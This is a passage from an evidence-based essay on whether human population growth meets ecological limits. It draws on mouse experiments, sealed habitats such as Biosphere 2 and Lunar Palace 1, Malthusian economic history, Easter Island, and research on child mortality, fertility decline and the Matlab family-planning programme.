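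Universe 25 was also a single experiment. *The Calhoun Experiment Study by Means of Agent-Based Modeling* (Gwizdałła and Duś, 2026) simulated it with rules for each mouse's fertility, death and response to crowding. Only tens of the thousands of runs came close to Calhoun's count on day 315, and some simulated populations died out early. Gwizdałła and Duś could roughly reproduce the later rise and fall, but only by assuming that crowding harms mice in the ways Calhoun described, and they had to guess many figures he never published. The simulation shows that his explanation could account for the rise and fall, but not that it is correct.

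Mice that can leave seem to do much better. *Vocal communication is seasonal in social groups of wild, free-living house mice* (2025) describes a barn near Zürich where mice have unlimited food and can come and go. Researchers introduced 12 mice in 2002, and the population has since grown to between 400 and 600 adults. Its one major crash came in 2021, when cats preyed on the mice after researchers removed half of their nest boxes.

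Even if crowding destroyed Universe 25, it might have done so through a mechanism that people don't share. Female mice in crowded conditions give off a chemical that repels other mice, raises their stress hormones and, after long exposure, suppresses reproduction, according to *Pheromone of grouped female mice impairs genome stability in male mice* (2023). When the zoologist J. Z. Young warned Calhoun against extrapolating from mice to people, Calhoun answered that the burden of proof should fall on anyone who claims that species differ, which is a reasonable rule for deciding what to investigate but a poor one for forecasting.

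From the late 1960s, social scientists looked for similar effects of crowding on people in laboratories, prisons, student dormitories and cities. Ramsden and Adams report that some found more social and health problems at higher densities, others found no connection, and a few found fewer problems. Critics argued that blaming density drew attention away from poverty.

Calhoun, who ran the most famous overpopulation experiment, was more hopeful than his readers, and his view of human population growth was closer to Condorcet's than to Malthus's. He thought that crowding had driven people to invent new technologies and social roles, so that each person could still deal with a manageable number of others. He also opposed legal limits on family size.

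### Biosphere 2

In September 1991 eight people moved into Biosphere 2, a sealed glass building in Arizona, and stayed for two years. It covered 1.2 hectares, or about 1,500 square metres per person, and contained a small rainforest, an ocean with a coral reef, a savanna, a marsh and a desert. The building received sunlight, electricity and information from outside and recycled its air, water and waste.

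The crew grew about four-fifths of their food on some 2,000 square metres of farmland. They ate mostly grain, beans, vegetables and fruit, with a little milk, eggs and meat. For the first six months they averaged about 1,780 calories a day while doing farm work. Roy Walford, the crew's physician and one of its eight members, recorded a fall in the men's average weight from 74 to 62 kilograms.

Air turned out to be a bigger problem than food. According to Earth Magazine's *Benchmarks*, oxygen fell from 21% to 14% in 16 months, which made life there like living on a Himalayan peak. The crew had headaches and felt exhausted. When Walford could no longer complete a simple calculation, the managers had oxygen pumped in.

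The builders had filled the farm with rich soil, and microbes used up oxygen as they broke down its organic matter. This should have added a similar amount of carbon dioxide to the air, but much of it was missing. Wally Broecker and Jeff Severinghaus, geochemists at Columbia University, found that the building's concrete had absorbed the missing carbon dioxide, along with the oxygen it contained.

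The loss averaged only about 140 parts per million a day. Less than 10% of the air leaked out each year, and in a leakier building fresh air would have hidden the problem. A sealed habitat is useful for revealing slow imbalances like this, including ones its designers never thought of. It is much less useful for learning what happens next, because the remedy came from outside. The Earth has no outside supplier, but it has far more air per person, so people have longer to notice a problem and respond.

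### Lunar Palace 1

Beihang University in Beijing designed its sealed habitat, Lunar Palace 1, for people rather than ecosystems. Three people lived in it for 105 days in 2014, and Beihang University reports that the system recycled 97% of its materials. Another test, in 2017–18, lasted 370 days (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2024). Two teams of four took turns, staying for 60, 200 and 110 days. They had 160 square metres of floor and 120 square metres of crops on three tiers under electric lamps. They grew 35 kinds of plant and fed leaves and straw to mealworms, which they ate for protein.

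The habitat recycled all of its oxygen and water. The crew grew 73% of their food by dry weight and brought in the rest, while the waste unit broke down 67% of the solid waste. The overall recycling rate, measured by weight, was 98.2%, but this makes the habitat seem more self-sufficient than it was. Each person used 18.6 kilograms of water a day and ate only about half a kilogram of food, not counting its water, so bringing in about a quarter of the food barely lowered the overall rate.

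The teams had to manage the air constantly. The second team used about 12% more energy than the first, so they breathed out more carbon dioxide. Above 3,000 parts per million, the gas slowed the plants' growth, so they absorbed less of it. The teams restored the balance by changing the hours of light and how fast they fermented waste. In deliberate power cuts, carbon dioxide rose by 250 to 310 parts per million an hour, about as much as the Earth's atmosphere would gain in a century at its recent pace.

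The university's team is preparing experiments for a space station and the Moon. Those might show whether crops and microbes behave the same way in low gravity, but they would still leave out most of what determines human numbers. Nobody was born in Biosphere 2 or Lunar Palace 1, or had to manufacture a lamp or a pump there. A crew short of wheat can't buy it from a neighbour or wait for higher prices to draw in more farmers. Experiments in these habitats can measure what a person needs with a given set of equipment, which is still useful for estimating carrying capacity.

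### Area and power for one person

The table uses published figures to roughly compare four habitats, including a two-person Japanese test and a four-person Chinese test in 2016. The last column divides the planted area by the share of food it supplied. That share is approximate for Biosphere 2 and calculated by dry weight for the others.

| Habitat | Length of test | Planted area per person | Food grown inside | Area for a full diet |
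|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosphere 2 | 2 years | 250 m² | about 80% | about 310 m² |
| Chinese test, 2016 | 180 days | 65 m² | 55% | 118 m² |
| Japanese test | 28 days | 75 m² | 92–95% | about 80 m² |
| Lunar Palace 1 | 370 days | 30 m² | 73% | 41 m² |

The Japanese result is the least reliable for this purpose, because most crops take longer than 28 days to grow, so they must have been planted before the crew arrived. The figure for Lunar Palace 1 may also be a little low, since the food its crew brought in included meat, which takes more land to produce than vegetables.

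At 41 square metres each, the world's 8.3 billion people would need about 340,000 square kilometres of crops, slightly less than the area of Germany. Lunar Palace 1 could use so little land because its lamps were bright and half of the growing space was lit day and night. The lamps delivered between 250 and 800 micromoles of light per square metre each second (a micromole is about 600,000 trillion particles of light). If each cabin held half the crops, the lamps ran in the middle of their range, and each joule of electricity produced 3 micromoles of light, as in good modern lamps, lighting would take about 4 kilowatts per person around the clock, or 5.6 kilowatts for a full diet. A person's food supplies energy at a rate of only about 0.1 kilowatts.

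For everyone alive, that comes to about 46 trillion watts, more than twice the power the world now uses for all purposes. Pumps and cooling would add to it. Better lamps could cut the lighting power by less than half, because 3 micromoles per joule is already more than half the physical limit. Larger savings would have to come from the plants. Ordinary farms need far more land, but they use sunlight instead of electric light.

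## Evidence from past populations

Before about 1800, nearly everyone lived by farming or foraging, and almost all their energy came from plants, animals, wind and water. Their societies lasted for centuries, raised children and sometimes invented new tools, which no crew in a sealed habitat has done. If Malthus was right about them, better land and better technology should have made a country more crowded but its people no richer.

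### Density and income up to 1500

In *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* (2011), Ashraf and Galor tested this by comparing countries in the years 1, 1000 and 1500. They took population figures from Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's 1978 atlas, and income figures from estimates by the economic historian Angus Maddison. They judged the quality of each country's land by its soil, temperature and share of arable land.

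The effect of technology was harder to isolate, because population may also affect technology, as Kremer and Boserup argued. As a proxy for technology, Ashraf and Galor used the number of years since a country's people took up farming, because early farmers tended to have more advanced writing, metalwork and transport later. They traced part of the difference in starting dates to the number of wild plant and animal species in each region that people could domesticate. Medieval population density can't have affected where wild wheat grew thousands of years earlier. So if places that farmed earlier because of these species also had denser medieval populations, early farming probably caused the higher density, provided the species didn't affect medieval populations in any other way.

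Across 147 countries in 1500, a 10% longer history of farming was associated with about 11% more people per square kilometre, and 10% higher land productivity with about 6% more. The estimated effect of early farming was half as large again when Ashraf and Galor used the wild species available for domestication to estimate it. In the 31 countries with income figures for 1500, a 10% longer history of farming was associated with 14% higher population density but only 1.5% higher income, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

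Thirty-one countries is a small sample, and an effect on income of up to about 4% would also fit the data. Ashraf and Galor had too few income figures to repeat the wild-species test for income. Their evidence that technology raised population density is therefore stronger than their evidence that it left income unchanged.

The population figures are also unreliable. McEvedy and Jones admitted that for many countries they had almost no evidence from before the late Middle Ages. They gave Afghanistan half of Iran's population in every year before 1900, and sometimes estimated a population from the density they thought likely for its kind of economy. If a historian using that method assumes that advanced farming supports dense populations, the estimates will seem to confirm it. Where the atlas covers only a region, Ashraf and Galor assumed the same density in every country within it, which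 is how they obtained figures for three-quarters of the countries in their sample from the Americas.

### Wages after the Black Death

England has better records. Ashraf and Galor's model implies that a plague raises incomes only until the population recovers.

The Black Death reached England in 1348. Together with later outbreaks, it cut the population from nearly 5 million to about 2 million by 1450. Employers had to compete for workers, and a law of 1351 failed to hold wages at their old level. By the mid-fifteenth century, a building labourer's daily wage bought roughly twice as much as before the plague. The population then recovered to about 4 million by 1600, and labourers lost most of this gain.

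Farming technology had changed little, so the extra land per worker is the obvious explanation for the rise. Daily wages probably exaggerate it, because labourers who earned more could afford to work fewer days. Plague kept returning, and the population took several generations to recover. During that time, people lived much better than their great-grandparents had. The pattern weakened from the mid-seventeenth century. England had about twice as many people in 1800 as in 1600, yet its labourers were no poorer.

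The economic historian Gregory Clark applied Malthus's theory to nearly all of history before 1800. Persson (2008), in *The Malthus delusion*, objected that Clark dismissed Maddison's income estimates as inconsistent with the logic of a Malthusian economy. Anyone who rejects data for that reason can no longer use data to test the theory. Ashraf and Galor had the opposite worry, that Maddison might have assumed stagnation when he filled gaps in the data. When they gave more weight to countries with more frequent income figures, the effect of technology on income stayed small.

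### Lands that the sea cut off

Malthus's theory doesn't explain where extra output came from. If Kremer was right that more people have more ideas, a large isolated region should have advanced faster than a small one.

Kremer used the end of the last ice age as a natural experiment. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the seas and flooded the land bridges between the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, a small island near Tasmania. He assumed all five regions began with similar technology and population density, so those with more land had more people.

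By 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology. The Americas came next, with the farming, cities and calendars of the Aztecs and Maya. Australians were hunter-gatherers, as were Tasmanians, who lacked the boomerangs, spear-throwers and handled stone tools that Australians used. The people of Flinders Island had died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them.

Kremer also calculated the population density his equations implied for each region. He gave every region the same starting density, about 0.03 people per square kilometre, and chose the level of inventiveness that made the result match the Old World's actual density.

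| Region | Land (million km²) | Population around 1500 | People per km² | Kremer's calculated density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 million | 4.85 | 4.85 (by design) |
| Americas | 38 | 14 million | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 1,200–5,000 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | about 0.001 | 0 | 0 | not given |

The regions rank in exactly the same order by technology as by land area. Kremer points out that the probability of this happening by chance is 1 in 24 for the four inhabited regions, and 1 in 120 if Flinders Island is included.

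The densities fit less well. The Americas had more than six times the calculated density, even with a population estimate Kremer calls low. Tasmania may have been more or less crowded than Australia. Colonists' guesses at its original population ranged from 2,000 to 20,000, and the highest would give it about ten times the density the table gives for Australia. Kremer replies that over half of Australia is desert, so people there were more crowded on the land they could use.

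A bigger problem is that a large landmass contains more species as well as more people. The Old World may have led because it had wheat, cattle and horses, and Ashraf and Galor's results suggest that such species mattered a great deal. With only five regions, nobody can separate the effect of having more useful species from the effect of having more people.

Tasmania also shows that people can lose technology. Discover's *Ten Thousand Years of Solitude* describes the island's isolation as the longest known in human history. During that time Tasmanians stopped making bone tools, which archaeologists know they once had. In a small population, a craft can disappear when the few people who know it die without teaching it. Kremer thought such losses mattered for places like Flinders Island but not much for the world as a whole.

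### Boserup: crowding changes how people farm

Boserup's argument in *The Conditions of Agricultural Growth* (1965) begins with how often farmers plant the same field. Where land is plentiful, they clear a patch of forest, plant it for a year or two and then leave it for twenty years or more. As their numbers grow, they come back sooner, before the forest has regrown. Eventually they plant every year, or several times a year.

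Each step towards more frequent cropping produces more food per hectare but needs more work. Farmers who return to a plot early find grass, which they must plough, and land that is never left fallow needs manure, weeding and sometimes irrigation. Boserup thought that food per hour of work usually fell. Farmers who know about a more intensive method therefore have good reason to avoid it until they run short of land.

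Much of her evidence came from Asia and Africa. Her most persuasive cases are those in which farming became less intensive as population density fell. When farmers moved to emptier land, or their own region lost people, they often went back to leaving fields fallow for years. They still knew the intensive, higher-yielding methods but no longer needed them.

Later comparisons of tropical farming communities have mostly confirmed that people in denser areas plant their fields more often. The evidence on whether the farmers end up better off is more mixed. In Machakos, a dry, hilly district of Kenya, the population grew about fivefold between the 1930s and 1990. Mary Tiffen, Michael Mortimore and Francis Gichuki reported in *More People, Less Erosion* (1994) that farmers there terraced the slopes, erosion declined and output per person rose. However, Machakos is close to Nairobi, which gave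 farmers a market for their crops and wages to invest. The anthropologist Clifford Geertz described rice farmers in Java who fed more and more people by tending each field more carefully, with little gain per person. The economists Derek Headey and Thomas Jayne found in 2014 that crowding in Africa had shortened fallows but brought little extra fertiliser or irrigation, a combination that wears out the soil.

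Boserup's theory is better at explaining when farmers adopt methods they already know than where new methods come from. Even so, it undermines estimates of carrying capacity that assume farmers will keep their existing methods, such as those William Allan made in Northern Rhodesia. Farmers in a district that looks overpopulated by that standard may be about to change how they farm.

### Easter Island

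Farmers may also adapt too slowly. For decades the standard example was Easter Island, or Rapa Nui, which covers 164 square kilometres and lies 3,700 kilometres from South America. According to the collapse theory, the islanders grew in number to about 15,000 and cut down the forest, and most of them then died in famine and war in the 1600s. European visitors in the 1700s estimated the population at 1,500 to 3,000.

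In 1998 the economists James Brander and Scott Taylor turned this story into two equations:

dR/dt = gR(1 − R/K) − hPR

dP/dt = P(fhR − m)

R is the island's stock of forest and soil, and P is the number of people. The first equation applies Verhulst's equation to this stock instead of the population, and subtracts what people harvest. K here is the largest stock the island can hold, g is how fast the stock regrows, and h is how effectively people harvest it. In the second equation, m is the rate at which the population would shrink if people harvested nothing, and f is how much a bigger harvest speeds up population growth.

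Brander and Taylor's model starts with 40 settlers in the year 400 and a resource that regrows by at most 4% a decade. The population rises to about 10,000 after roughly 800 years, when nearly half of the resource is gone. The population then falls below 4,000 by 1722, when the first Europeans arrived, and eventually settles near 4,800.

The population overshoots because the stock regrows slowly. While trees are plentiful, harvests are good and families grow, even though people are already cutting more than grows back. By the time poor harvests stop the population from growing, the island has more people than regrowth can support, so the stock keeps shrinking. If the resource regrows about nine times as fast, the population in the same equations rises almost smoothly to a plateau. Brander and Taylor thought this might explain why islands with faster-growing palms had escaped Easter Island's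 fate.

More recent evidence puts the first settlement at around 1250. If the 40 settlers arrive then, the same equations and values give about 2,600 people in 1722, with numbers still rising. That agrees with the visitors' estimates without a collapse. Brander and Taylor showed how a collapse could happen, but there may not have been enough time for one on the island.

DNA provides a more direct test. Moreno-Mayar, Sousa da Mota and colleagues (2024), in *Ancient Rapanui genomes reveal resilience and pre-European contact with the Americas*, sequenced the genomes of 15 Rapanui islanders who were probably born before the 1860s. When a population shrinks to a few people, their descendants inherit many of the same stretches of DNA, so geneticists can estimate how the number of ancestors changed over time. The number of ancestors was lowest about 800 years before these islanders were born and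 rose steadily afterwards.

The team then simulated populations that had also crashed in the 1600s. Crashes that left half of the people or fewer did not match the genomes, though the analysis might have missed a smaller decline. The genomes also fitted growth of less than 0.3% a year, while Brander and Taylor's population initially grows by 0.9% a year. Their equations may therefore give the right population for 1722 but misdescribe how it changed before then.

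Evidence from farmland is weaker. The islanders covered some fields with broken rock, which kept the soil moist, sheltered the plants and released minerals. In *Island-wide characterization of agricultural production challenges the demographic collapse hypothesis*, Davis, DiNapoli and colleagues (2024) trained a computer model to find these gardens in infrared satellite images. They found only 0.76 square kilometres of them, while an earlier survey had estimated between 4.9 and 21.1. From this they calculated that the gardens could have grown enough sweet potatoes for at most 3,901 people. Earlier work had put the figure at about 16,000.

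That calculation appears to contain a tenfold error. It uses 760 hectares of gardens, but 0.76 square kilometres is 76 hectares, which by the same method would feed at most about 390 people. Visitors saw many more people than that, so if the map is right, most of the food must have come from elsewhere, and the gardens can't be used to estimate the island's total population. Critics had already complained that Davis and colleagues missed known gardens on the slopes of a volcano and left out other kinds of farming, according to Archaeology Magazine's *How Many People Lived on Rapa Nui?*. The archaeologist Jo Anne Van Tilburg called their conclusion an "overreach" in Live Science's *Easter Island's population never collapsed because it never got that big*.

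The islanders seem to have avoided a collapse. Their population did not halve, even though the island had lost its forest and much of its rain. Balascio, Bradley and colleagues studied leaf waxes in mud from two wetlands and found that a long drought began in the mid-1500s. The hydrogen in these waxes varies with rainfall. The dataset, *Data from: Prolonged drought on Rapa Nui during the decline of megalithic monument construction*, puts average rainfall between 1550 and 1720 at 600 to 800 millimetres a year below the average of the previous three centuries.

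Easter Island's population did crash later. Peruvian slave raiders kidnapped a third of the islanders in the 1860s, and smallpox then reduced the population to about 110.

### Drought in the American Southwest

Drought emptied the region around Mesa Verde, in what is now Colorado. Probably more than 20,000 people grew maize there in the mid-1200s, but by about 1285 almost nobody was left.

*Consequences of climate-driven relocation in the Prehispanic US Southwest* describes how a famine drove out an entire society. At Cowboy Wash, people left without most of their belongings. At Castle Rock Pueblo, attackers killed at least 40 residents in a battle that ended the village. At nearby Sand Canyon Pueblo, many families burned their houses before leaving. Some people who were too old or ill to travel stayed and scavenged.

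Tree rings make the timing unusually clear. Trees grow narrow rings in dry years, so building timbers record the climate, and the outermost ring shows when the tree was felled. A severe drought began in 1276, and construction stopped within a few years.

Lack of food alone probably doesn't explain why everyone left. The archaeologist Carla Van West reconstructed maize harvests in part of the region and found that the land could have fed many of its people even in the worst years. The rest may have left because of violence, earlier damage to game and woodland, and the departure of neighbours. The region's population collapsed, but many of its people survived by moving south, where their descendants still live. People would have nowhere else to go if the whole world ran short.

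### Estimating population from radiocarbon dates

Few places have such good tree-ring evidence, so archaeologists elsewhere often use radiocarbon dates to track population. Living things contain a little radioactive carbon-14. After they die, the amount halves every 5,730 years, so archaeologists can date charcoal or bone by how much is left. More people light more fires and eat more meals, and so leave more material to date. Researchers add up the dates from a region, spreading each one over the years it might belong to. The rises and falls in the resulting curve are a rough guide to those in the population, though the curve's height can't be converted directly into a number of people.

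Several biases affect the curve:

- Older remains have had more time to decay, which makes early populations look too small.
- The amount of carbon-14 in the air has varied, so dates from some periods bunch together and create false peaks.
- Archaeologists collect more dates from sites and periods that interest them.
- People may start burning more wood or burying their dead differently, which changes the count even if their numbers stay the same.

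Researchers can reduce some of these biases, for example by counting many dates from one site as a single observation. They can also simulate a steadily growing population and check whether the real curve differs from the simulated one by more than chance would explain.

Evidence that does not depend on what archaeologists choose to date is a better safeguard. The paper *Population discontinuity in the Paris Basin* compares a population decline among early European farmers with ancient pollen. The pollen shows that forest grew back in the Paris Basin between 2900 and 2500 BC, as it also did in parts of Europe after the Black Death, which suggests that people had abandoned their fields.

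The choice of region matters too. *Divergent demographic responses to the Kikai-Akahoya volcanic catastrophe in mid-Holocene Japan* uses radiocarbon dates to track forager populations before and after a huge eruption about 7,300 years ago. The population in the south of Kyushu, the nearest large island, was already falling before the eruption. In the north-west it grew both before and after, possibly helped by refugees. A single curve for the whole of Japan would have hidden both trends.

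### Applying the record to industrial societies

Malthus's theory fits farming societies fairly well because output depended heavily on land, better-off people had more surviving children, and invention was slow. By Kremer's figures, the world's population grew by about 0.07% a year between AD 1 and 1600. In his equations, that corresponds to technology improving by little more than 0.02% a year.

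In industrial societies, technology improves far faster than it did before 1800, farmland accounts for a small share of output, and richer families generally have fewer children. The Old World now has about 85 people per square kilometre, compared with fewer than 5 in 1500, and its people are much better off. Evidence that higher incomes led to population growth before 1800 is therefore a poor basis for predicting that they will do so again.

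The record is more relevant to resources that regrow slowly. Industrial societies still depend on soils, forests, fisheries and groundwater, and the mechanism in Brander and Taylor's equations doesn't depend on the tools people use to harvest them. People today can trade with distant regions and borrow ideas from almost anyone, whereas Tasmanians could do neither for 10,000 years. But if a shortage affected every region at once, people would have to manage with what they had, as the people of Rapa Nui did.

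## Health care, survival and family size

Before 1800 most populations grew slowely even though women had many children, because about half of those children died before they could have any of their own. Health care has since prevented most such deaths. Lower child mortality makes a population grow much faster at first, but it also seems to be one reason people later choose small families.

The net reproduction rate (daughters per woman who survive to childbearing age) captures both effects, because it is the product of three numbers:

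net reproduction rate = total fertility rate × 0.488 × share surviving to childbearing age

Girls make up 48.8% of babies. If women have five children each and 45% of those children survive, each woman has an average of 1.10 surviving daughters. With about 28 years between generations, the population then grows by roughly 0.3% a year and doubles in 210 years. If women still have five children but 95% survive, the average rises to 2.32 surviving daughters, and the population grows by about 3% a year and doubles in 23 years.

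Better survival can raise the net reproduction rate, the average number of daughters per woman who live to childbearing age, only until survival reaches 100%. Raising survival from 95% to 100% would add just 5% to the rate. If women have 1.6 children each, even perfect survival gives a rate of only 0.78, so each generation is about a fifth smaller than the one before.

### How far death rates have fallen

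The child mortality figures below come from *Child mortality fell to a record low. Then progress stalled* (Parrou and Kraus, 2026). The life expectancies are United Nations estimates, except the 1800 figure, which comes from the historian James Riley.

| Year | Children who died before age five | World life expectancy at birth |
|---|---|---|
| 1800 | more than 2 in 5 | about 29 years |
| 1950 | nearly 1 in 4 | 46 |
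| 1990 | 1 in 11 | 64 |
| 2024 | 1 in 27 | 73 |

Even when life expectancy was 29, people who reached 20 could often expect to live into their fifties or sixties. The average was low because so many children died. The figures for 1800 are rough, since few countries kept records then. Our World in Data's *Child mortality rate* has a series that starts in 1751, but United Nations estimates begin only in 1932, and only for some countries.

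About 4.9 million children under five died in 2024, less than half as many as in 2000, but the yearly rate of improvement has dropped by more than 60% since 2015, according to WHO's *Progress in reducing child deaths slows* (2026).

Researchers disagree about what reduced deaths before 1940. The physician Thomas McKeown gave most of the credit to better food, because deaths from tuberculosis in England had been falling for decades before doctors could cure it. The economists David Cutler and Grant Miller thought clean water explained nearly half of the decline in deaths in American cities in the early twentieth century. Mark Anderson, Kerwin Charles and Daniel Rees later corrected errors in the data and found a much smaller effect.

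Medicine mattered more after 1940. Penicillin cured many kinds of pneumonia, streptomycin cured tuberculosis, and the insecticide DDT killed the mosquitoes that spread malaria. Andrew Shattock and colleagues estimated in 2024 that vaccines had saved 154 million lives in 50 years, most of them infants. Vaccines now reach most of the world's poor as well as its rich. WHO's *Global childhood immunization coverage inches forward despite conflict and hesitancy* (2026) reports that 85% of infants received three doses of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough in 2025.

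### The demographic transition

In most countries deaths fell first and births followed decades later, a change demographers call the *demographic transition*. Population grows fastest between the two declines. World population growth peaked at more than 2% a year in the 1960s, when women had over five children each and far more of those children survived than before. Judge, Saraswati and colleagues report in *Long-term benefits of curbing human population growth* that the world's total fertility rate had fallen to 2.32 by 2021. In sub-Saharan Africa the rate peaked later, at 6.81 in 1978, and had fallen only to 4.59 by 2021.

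The gap between the fall in deaths and the fall in births varies a great deal. In nineteenth-century France births fell at about the same time as deaths, and the population grew by less than half over the century. In England and Wales births fell much later, and the population more than tripled.

A critic had argued that the demographic transition accounts for the slowdown in world population growth without any ecological limit. Bradshaw, Judge and colleagues (2026) reply in *Reply to comment on ‘Global human population has surpassed Earth’s sustainable carrying capacity’* that the transition describes what happened but doesn't explain it, and that environmental and economic pressure could be among the reasons births fell. They are right on the first point, but it leaves open whether such pressure contributed much to the fall.

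### What happened when infections became curable

Wealth improves health and health may improve wealth, so their effects are hard to separate. The new drugs of the 1940s gave economists a way to do so, because the drugs reached poor countries that had done nothing to develop them.

In *Disease and Development*, Acemoglu and Johnson (2007) collected death rates around 1940 from 15 infectious diseases, including tuberculosis, malaria and pneumonia, in 47 countries. They added up each country's rates and called the total its predicted mortality. Once a remedy for a disease became available worldwide, they set the death rate from that disease to zero in every country, whether or not the country used the remedy well. Changes in predicted mortality therefore depended only on which diseases a country had in 1940 and when remedies appeared, not on how well its economy or government did afterwards.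 Countries with larger falls in predicted mortality gained more life expectancy after 1940, but not between 1900 and 1940, which suggests that the remedies caused the later gains.

By their estimate, a 1% rise in life expectancy increased a country's population by about 1.7% over 40 years and 2% over 60 years. The number of births also rose, because more girls lived to become mothers. Total output grew much less than population, so income per person was about 1.3% lower after 40 years than it would otherwise have been.

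In the countries that were poor in 1940, average life expectancy rose from 41 to 62 by 1980. Taken literally, the estimates imply that this gain doubled their populations and left income per person about 43% lower than it would otherwise have been. The statistical uncertainty around that loss runs from 9% to 64%. Incomes in these countries still more than doubled over the period, for other reasons.

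This looks like Malthus's theory in the twentieth century, but a shortage of land can explain only part of it. If land accounts for a third of output, as Kremer assumed, 1.7% more people would reduce income per person by about 0.6%. To explain the rest, Acemoglu and Johnson had to suppose that investment in machines and buildings had also lagged behind population, and that better health did little to raise productivity.

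In *Disease and Development Revisited*, Bloom, Canning and Fink (2013) offered a different explanation for why countries with larger gains in life expectancy grew more slowly. Sickly children often become less productive adults, so countries with poor health in 1940 might have grown slowly for decades whatever happened next. Those countries also gained the most life expectancy because they had the most to gain. Larger gains would then go with slower growth even if they did no economic harm. The correlation between life expectancy in 1940 and its later rise is −0.97, so their effects are almost impossible to separate. When Bloom and colleagues controlled for life expectancy in 1940, predicted mortality no longer helped to explain which countries' health improved.

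Acemoglu and Johnson (2014), in a reply titled *Disease and Development*, adjusted for life expectancy in 1900. With this adjustment, the estimated loss of income from a 1% gain in life expectancy fell from 1.3% to 0.1% for 1940–80, too small to distinguish from zero. For 1940–2000, the estimated loss was still 0.9%. None of their checks showed that longer lives had made people richer.

The demographic transition may explain part of the disagreement. In *Life Expectancy and Economic Growth*, Cervellati and Sunde (2011) divided the 47 countries by whether fertility had started to fall by 1940. Where it had not, longer lives meant faster population growth and, if anything, slower income growth, but in the other countries they went with faster income growth. The groups are small, but Cervellati and Sunde report in a VoxEU article that other ways of isolating the effect of health gave the same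 pattern.

Population rose because deaths fell steeply and births did not. It is uncertain whether people ended up poorer as a result, and Acemoglu and Johnson warn that the 1940s were unique. A similar improvement in health today would occur in countries where families are already much smaller.

### The Matlab programme

Health care also includes contraception. The best-known field test of its effects took place in Matlab, a poor farming district in the river delta of Bangladesh, where a cholera research centre had recorded births and deaths since 1966.

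In October 1977 the centre divided 149 villages into two areas. In 70 villages it employed local women to visit every married woman about once a fortnight, offer her a choice of contraceptives and help with side effects. The other 79 villages had only the ordinary government services. The centre later added tetanus vaccination for women and, from 1982, measles vaccination for children, followed by other vaccines and vitamin A.

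Contraceptive use in the programme villages rose from less than 10% of married women to about a third within two years. The economists Shareen Joshi and Paul Schultz compared the two areas using data from 1974, 1982 and 1996, and found that the programme had reduced fertility by about 17%. Regular visits seem to have been important. An earlier scheme in Matlab had only handed out pills and condoms, and the number of users soon dropped again.

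Children in the programme villages also became more likely to survive. Michael Koenig and colleagues compared about 8,000 children vaccinated against measles with the same number of similar unvaccinated children, and found the vaccinated children had a 46% lower death rate. Some of that difference may be due to other ways in which parents who accept vaccines differ from those who don't. Smaller families probably helped too, since babies born soon after a brother or sister are more likely to die.

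Births in Matlab fell before the measles vaccine arrived, while child mortality was still very high. So couples do not always wait for child deaths to fall before they have fewer children. Many women in Matlab already wanted fewer children, and the programme made it easier to have fewer.

Matlab is weaker evidence that contraceptive services can end population growth by themselves. A 17% reduction would lower fertility only from six children per woman to about five. Fertility also fell in the comparison villages, from more than six to fewer than four by the mid-1990s. Government family planning services, schooling and new ideas about family size may all have contributed to this fall. The centre chose two blocks of neighbouring villages instead of selecting villages at random, so some unnoticed difference between the areas could have affected the results.

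### Do fewer child deaths lead to fewer births?

Families are nearly always small in countries where few children die. Judge and colleagues report that, across countries, fertility is more closely related to child mortality than to access to contraception or women's education. They also describe a threshold of about 28 infant deaths per 1,000 births, above which fertility is on average one and a half times as high as below it.

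This is a correlation, and there are several ways to explain it:

- Parents who lose a child may try to have another.
- Parents who expect to lose children may have extra ones as insurance.
- A mother whose baby dies stops breastfeeding, which lets her conceive again sooner.
- Having many children close together makes each of them more likely to die, so high fertility can cause high child mortality.
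- Educated women tend both to have fewer children and to lose fewer of them.

Studies of individual families collected in Mark Montgomery and Barney Cohen's *From Death to Birth* (1998) generally find that a child's death leads to much less than one extra birth. So if parents responded to child deaths only by replacing the children they lost, saving a child's life would still increase the population. Insurance, or having extra children in case some die, could have a larger effect because it changes how many children every couple has, not just those who lose a child, but it is harder to measure.

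The insurance motive can explain why births fall when survival improves, but not why population growth would end. Suppose that 45% of children survive, and parents have five because they want 2.25 to survive. At 95% survival they need only 2.4 births. Births have halved, but the population still grows at 0.3% a year, as before. Growth ends only if parents also want fewer surviving children, and better survival alone gives them no obvious reason to.

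Bradshaw and colleagues use the Indian state of Kerala to argue that countries need not become rich before families shrink. Kerala was poor, but its total fertility rate had fallen to about 1.8 by 1991. Saudi Arabia, which was far richer, averaged 5.78 between 1980 and 2000, and the United Arab Emirates averaged 4.34.

These cases are strong evidence against income as the main cause, but weaker evidence about the role of child mortality. About 16 of every 1,000 infants died in Kerala in 1991, compared with 80 in India as a whole. Kerala's women were also far more likely to be able to read. Lower infant mortality, higher female literacy or both could explain the state's small families.

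The Emirates are more informative. Infant mortality there was already about 14 per 1,000 in 1990, half Judge and colleagues' threshold. Parents could be almost certain that their children would survive, yet women still had more than four children each. Fertility has since fallen to about 1.2 children per woman, so better survival may have taken time to lower it. But women's education and employment rose over the same years and may have mattered more.

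The evidence suggests that lower child mortality helps to reduce births, but that it is neither sufficient nor always necessary. In Matlab births fell while many children were still dying, and in the Gulf they stayed high after most child deaths had stopped. Saving children is worthwhile whether or not it lowers births. Over a few decades, the extra survivors will usually outnumber the births avoided.

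### Could longer lives restart growth?

Nearly all children in rich countries now survive to adulthood, so most further gains in life expectancy there will come from older people living longer. Unlike saving children, this will add few births, because most older people have already had all the children they will have.

If the number of births per year stays constant, the population eventually settles at yearly births multiplied by life expectancy. With 130 million births a year, roughly today's number, a life expectancy of 73 gives 9.5 billion people and a life expectancy of 100 gives 13 billion. The population grows while lives are getting longer, then levels off.

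Reducing mortality can still affect population size for a few decades. *Investments in health and mortality reduction to address population decline* compares lowering death rates to Japan's level with raising fertility immediately to replacement, as ways to slow population loss by 2050. In at least 28 countries and territories, lower death rates would slow the loss more. Bulgaria, for example, would have 6.3 million people in 2050 with Japanese death rates, 5.9 million with replacement fertility and 5.5 million with neither. After 2050, the advantage would gradually shift to higher fertility, because the additional children would grow up and have children of their own.

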